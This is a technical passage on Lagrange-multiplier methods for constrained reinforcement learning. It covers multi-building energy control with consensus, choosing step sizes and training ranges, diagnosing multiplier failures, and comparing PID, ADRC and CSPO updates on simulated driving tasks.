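| | Consensus | Central controller |
|---|---|---|
| Grid use (limit 47.14 kWh) | 44.89 kWh | 44.89 kWh |
| Energy cost | 0.086% higher | – |
| Runs within the limit | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Multiplier | 1.49 | 2.11 |

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that the policies are robust to differences in the multiplier, but the test may have been easy. Buildings that must meet all their demand can change when they use the grid but have little control over their total use, so the total may hardly depend on the multiplier.

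Their bound on the violation assumes that the average multiplier converges to the central optimum. The accounting inequality needs no such assumption, but it bounds a weighted average of grid use, because the consensus step preserves an average in which each building counts in proportion to its number of neighbours. Suppose three buildings stand in a row and may use 3 units in total. The middle one has two neighbours and so has a weight of 1/2, while the others have weights of 1/4. If the middle building uses nothing and the others use 2 units each, the weighted average equals the equal share of 1, but total use is 4. The problem disappears if all buildings have the same number of neighbours, or if each exchange moves two neighbours' multipliers by equal and opposite amounts.

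The method needs only one trained policy for each type of building. Training two policies took 27 minutes, and the same two served systems of up to 1,000 buildings. Running time was proportional to the number of buildings. Reusing policies this way depends on no building's actions affecting another's state, an assumption that would fail for robots that can block each other.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 policies without state augmentation, each for one fixed pair of multipliers. Only 7 kept grid use within the limit without letting postponed demand grow.

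### Choosing the settings

Uslu and colleagues call the step size the most important setting during execution. In their tests, steps from 0.05 to 0.25 worked best. Smaller steps took noticeably longer to bring the worst-served receivers up to the minimum. Larger steps reduced the total rate, caused more epochs with violations and gradually removed the benefit of good starting multipliers. This range doesn't apply to other tasks, because the right step size depends on the units of the rewards. If a designer measures energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, each surplus becomes 1,000 times as large and the best multiplier becomes a thousandth as large. The step size must then be a millionth as large to produce the same behaviour.

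The right epoch length depends on how long the effects of an action last. In the wireless task, the power a transmitter uses now doesn't affect its future channel, so five steps are enough. A patrolling robot needs time to travel, which is one reason Agorio and colleagues chose 1,000 steps.

The training range must include the multipliers that the policy will encounter. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues drew the grid multiplier from 0 to 15 and the multiplier for unmet demand from $-25$ to 25. The second can be negative because the buildings must meet their demand exactly, so its update has no cut-off at zero. If the machine that works or idles trained only on multipliers up to 0.9, it would learn that working is always best. It might then keep working at any higher value, in which case the multiplier would rise forever.

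Training on a wide range of multipliers is safer but spreads the training over many values that never occur. One remedy is to draw the multipliers from trial runs, as in the wireless system. A simpler remedy works when there is no main reward, because doubling all the multipliers then doubles every weighted reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer can therefore divide the multipliers by the largest one before passing them to the policy, and train only on values from 0 to 1.

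### Recognising failure

The multipliers are also useful for diagnosis:

| Observation | Likely cause | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier rises in proportion to time | The threshold is out of reach, or the policy doesn't respond | Test the policy at several fixed multipliers |
| A multiplier stays at its cap | The same, or the cap is too low | Raise the cap and extend the training range |
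| Copies held by different agents drift apart | Too little communication | Add links or consensus steps |
| A constraint keeps a surplus although its multiplier is often positive | The cut-off at zero discards credit | Reduce the step size |
| The average approaches its threshold very slowly | Small steps or a low starting value | Start higher or take larger steps |

Every multiplier first rises to its working level, so growth is a warning sign only if it continues in proportion to time. If the multiplier never touches zero, its rise per epoch divided by $\eta$ is exactly the average shortfall. For example, a rise of 0.002 per epoch with $\eta = 0.1$ indicates a shortfall of 0.02, which is a first estimate of how far the threshold would have to drop.

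To find out whether the threshold or the policy is at fault, the designer can hold the multiplier fixed at several values, including a very high one, and measure the constraint's average at each. If the average doesn't change, the policy isn't responding to the multiplier. If it rises but levels off below the threshold, the threshold may be infeasible. Training a fresh policy on that constraint alone is a useful further check, because a policy stuck at a local optimum can also level off below the threshold. If several multipliers rise together, each threshold may be attainable on its own but not in combination with the others.

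A cap makes such failures harder to see, since a multiplier at its cap looks stable. The designer should also monitor every constraint, because in the buildings without consensus, grid use looked fine throughout and only the postponed demand revealed the problem. When Amaya-Corredor and colleagues lowered the grid limit to 20 percent of peak demand, postponed demand grew without bound even with consensus.

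### Adding a reaction to the present and the trend

The plain update reacts only to the total of past shortfalls, so it is slow to correct a new one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020, taken from the controllers that engineers use for temperature or speed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, restate it in continuous time. For epochs, with $v_k = -g_k$ as the latest shortfall, the rule is

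$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[K_P v_k + I_{k+1} + K_D(v_k - v_{k-1})\big]_+, \qquad I_{k+1} = I_k + K_I v_k .$$

The rule is called PID after its three terms. The proportional term responds to the present shortfall, the integral term $I$ to the sum of past shortfalls, and the derivative term to the latest change. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, only the integral term remains, and the rule becomes the plain update with step size $K_I$, except for where the cut-off at zero applies.

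The proportional term stops the learning machine from circling around its energy limit forever. Adding $K_P(p-0.3)$ to the multiplier changes the equation for the probability of working, $p$, to

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} + K_P\frac{dp}{dt} + (p-0.3) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a swing with friction. With $K_P = 0.2$, each cycle is about 47 percent smaller than the last.

The accounting inequality still applies, but to the integral and not to the multiplier. From the formula for $I$,

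$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} v_k = \frac{I_K - I_0}{K_I K},$$

so the average meets its threshold if $I_K/K$ tends to zero. Cutting the integral itself off at zero turns the equality into an upper bound, as in the plain update.

With this cut-off and a maximising policy, the earlier proof still applies. Each shortfall has size at most $B$, so the multiplier never differs from the integral by more than $(K_P + 2K_D)B$. The policy therefore comes within a fixed amount of maximising the weighted reward for the integral, and a fixed error doesn't affect whether the thresholds are met in the long run. A policy that is still learning may have larger errors, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

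### A moving target for the cost

Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it and compensates for it. They also replace the fixed cost limit $b$ with a moving target $r(t)$, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. This keeps the multiplier from jumping at the start of training, when costs are far too high.

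Substituting the estimate into the update gives a proportional, an integral and a derivative term in the difference between the cost and $r(t)$, plus a correction for the target's curvature. For fixed settings, the main difference from PID is the moving target. The method also differs in how it chooses the strength of the three terms, which it adjusts during training.

The integral now adds up costs above the target, so the accounting must include the amount by which the target exceeds the limit. If the cost starts at $x_0$ with no trend and the target falls at rate $c$, this amount is

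$$\int_0^\infty \big(r(t)-b\big)\,dt = \frac{2(x_0-b)}{c}.$$

It is finite, so its contribution to the long-run average shrinks to zero, but it can be large. With $c = 0.1$, a cost that starts 50 above the limit adds 1,000 to the accumulated violation.

The experiments used simulated driving tasks and several standard learning algorithms. Each cell gives the share of training in violation, followed by the average cost:

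| Task and learning algorithm | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, TD3 | 81%, 43.4 | 70%, 38.9 | 41%, 20.7 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55%, 31.0 | 45%, 25.8 | 29%, 20.5 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81%, 54.2 | 72%, 49.0 | 47%, 30.1 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71%, 40.8 | 72%, 40.3 | 68%, 39.4 |

ADRC had the fewest violations in every row, by margins ranging from large to negligible, but violations remained common. In a separate test on RacecarGoal with PPO, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 percent, so much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target. The method also still needs tuning, since changing one of its parameters from 0.01 to 1 in the same setting raised the rate from 20 to 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for PID.

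### Changing the policy's objective instead

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the multiplier update alone. Instead, they add a penalty to the policy's objective whenever the estimated cost exceeds its limit. In the policy's gradient, the penalty has the same effect as a higher multiplier,

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, w\, [\text{cost} - \text{limit}]_+ ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This is a proportional term that acts only during violations. The factor $w$ is small where a slight change in the policy changes the cost a lot, so the correction is gentler there and less likely to overshoot.

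Because $\lambda$ itself follows the plain rule, the accounting inequality holds for it unchanged. CSPO's typical cost at the end of training was below the limit of 25 on all nine simulated tasks, while the plain update and PID each exceeded the limit on four. On the task with a running cheetah, however, PID stayed within the limit and earned about 40 percent more reward than CSPO.

In these last two sets of experiments, the multipliers change only during training, and the user would deploy the final policy with no further updates. The accounting inequality then applies to the average cost of the policies used in training, not to the cost of the deployed policy.
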